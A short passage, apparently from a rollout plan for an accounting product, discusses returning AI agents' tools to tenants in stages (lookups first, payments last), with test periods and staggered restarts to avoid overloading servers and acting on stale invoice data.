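| 300 | 720,000 | Up to 3 |

The calculation assumes that monitoring catches every fault and that the first tenants use the product much as the others do. The vendor should therefore not choose only small companies with simple accounts for the first stage.

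Tools can also return in stages. Agents could get "look up customer" first, then "create invoice", and "record payment" last, because a wrong payment is the hardest mistake to correct. Each group of tools needs its own test period, since an hour of successful lookups doesn't show whether payments work.

A staged return also spreads out the backlog. If all 3,600 agents came back at once, many would start their delayed jobs together and could overload the servers. Some of those jobs would be out of date, so the bookkeeper's assistant, for instance, should fetch a new list of overdue invoices before sending the reminders it missed.
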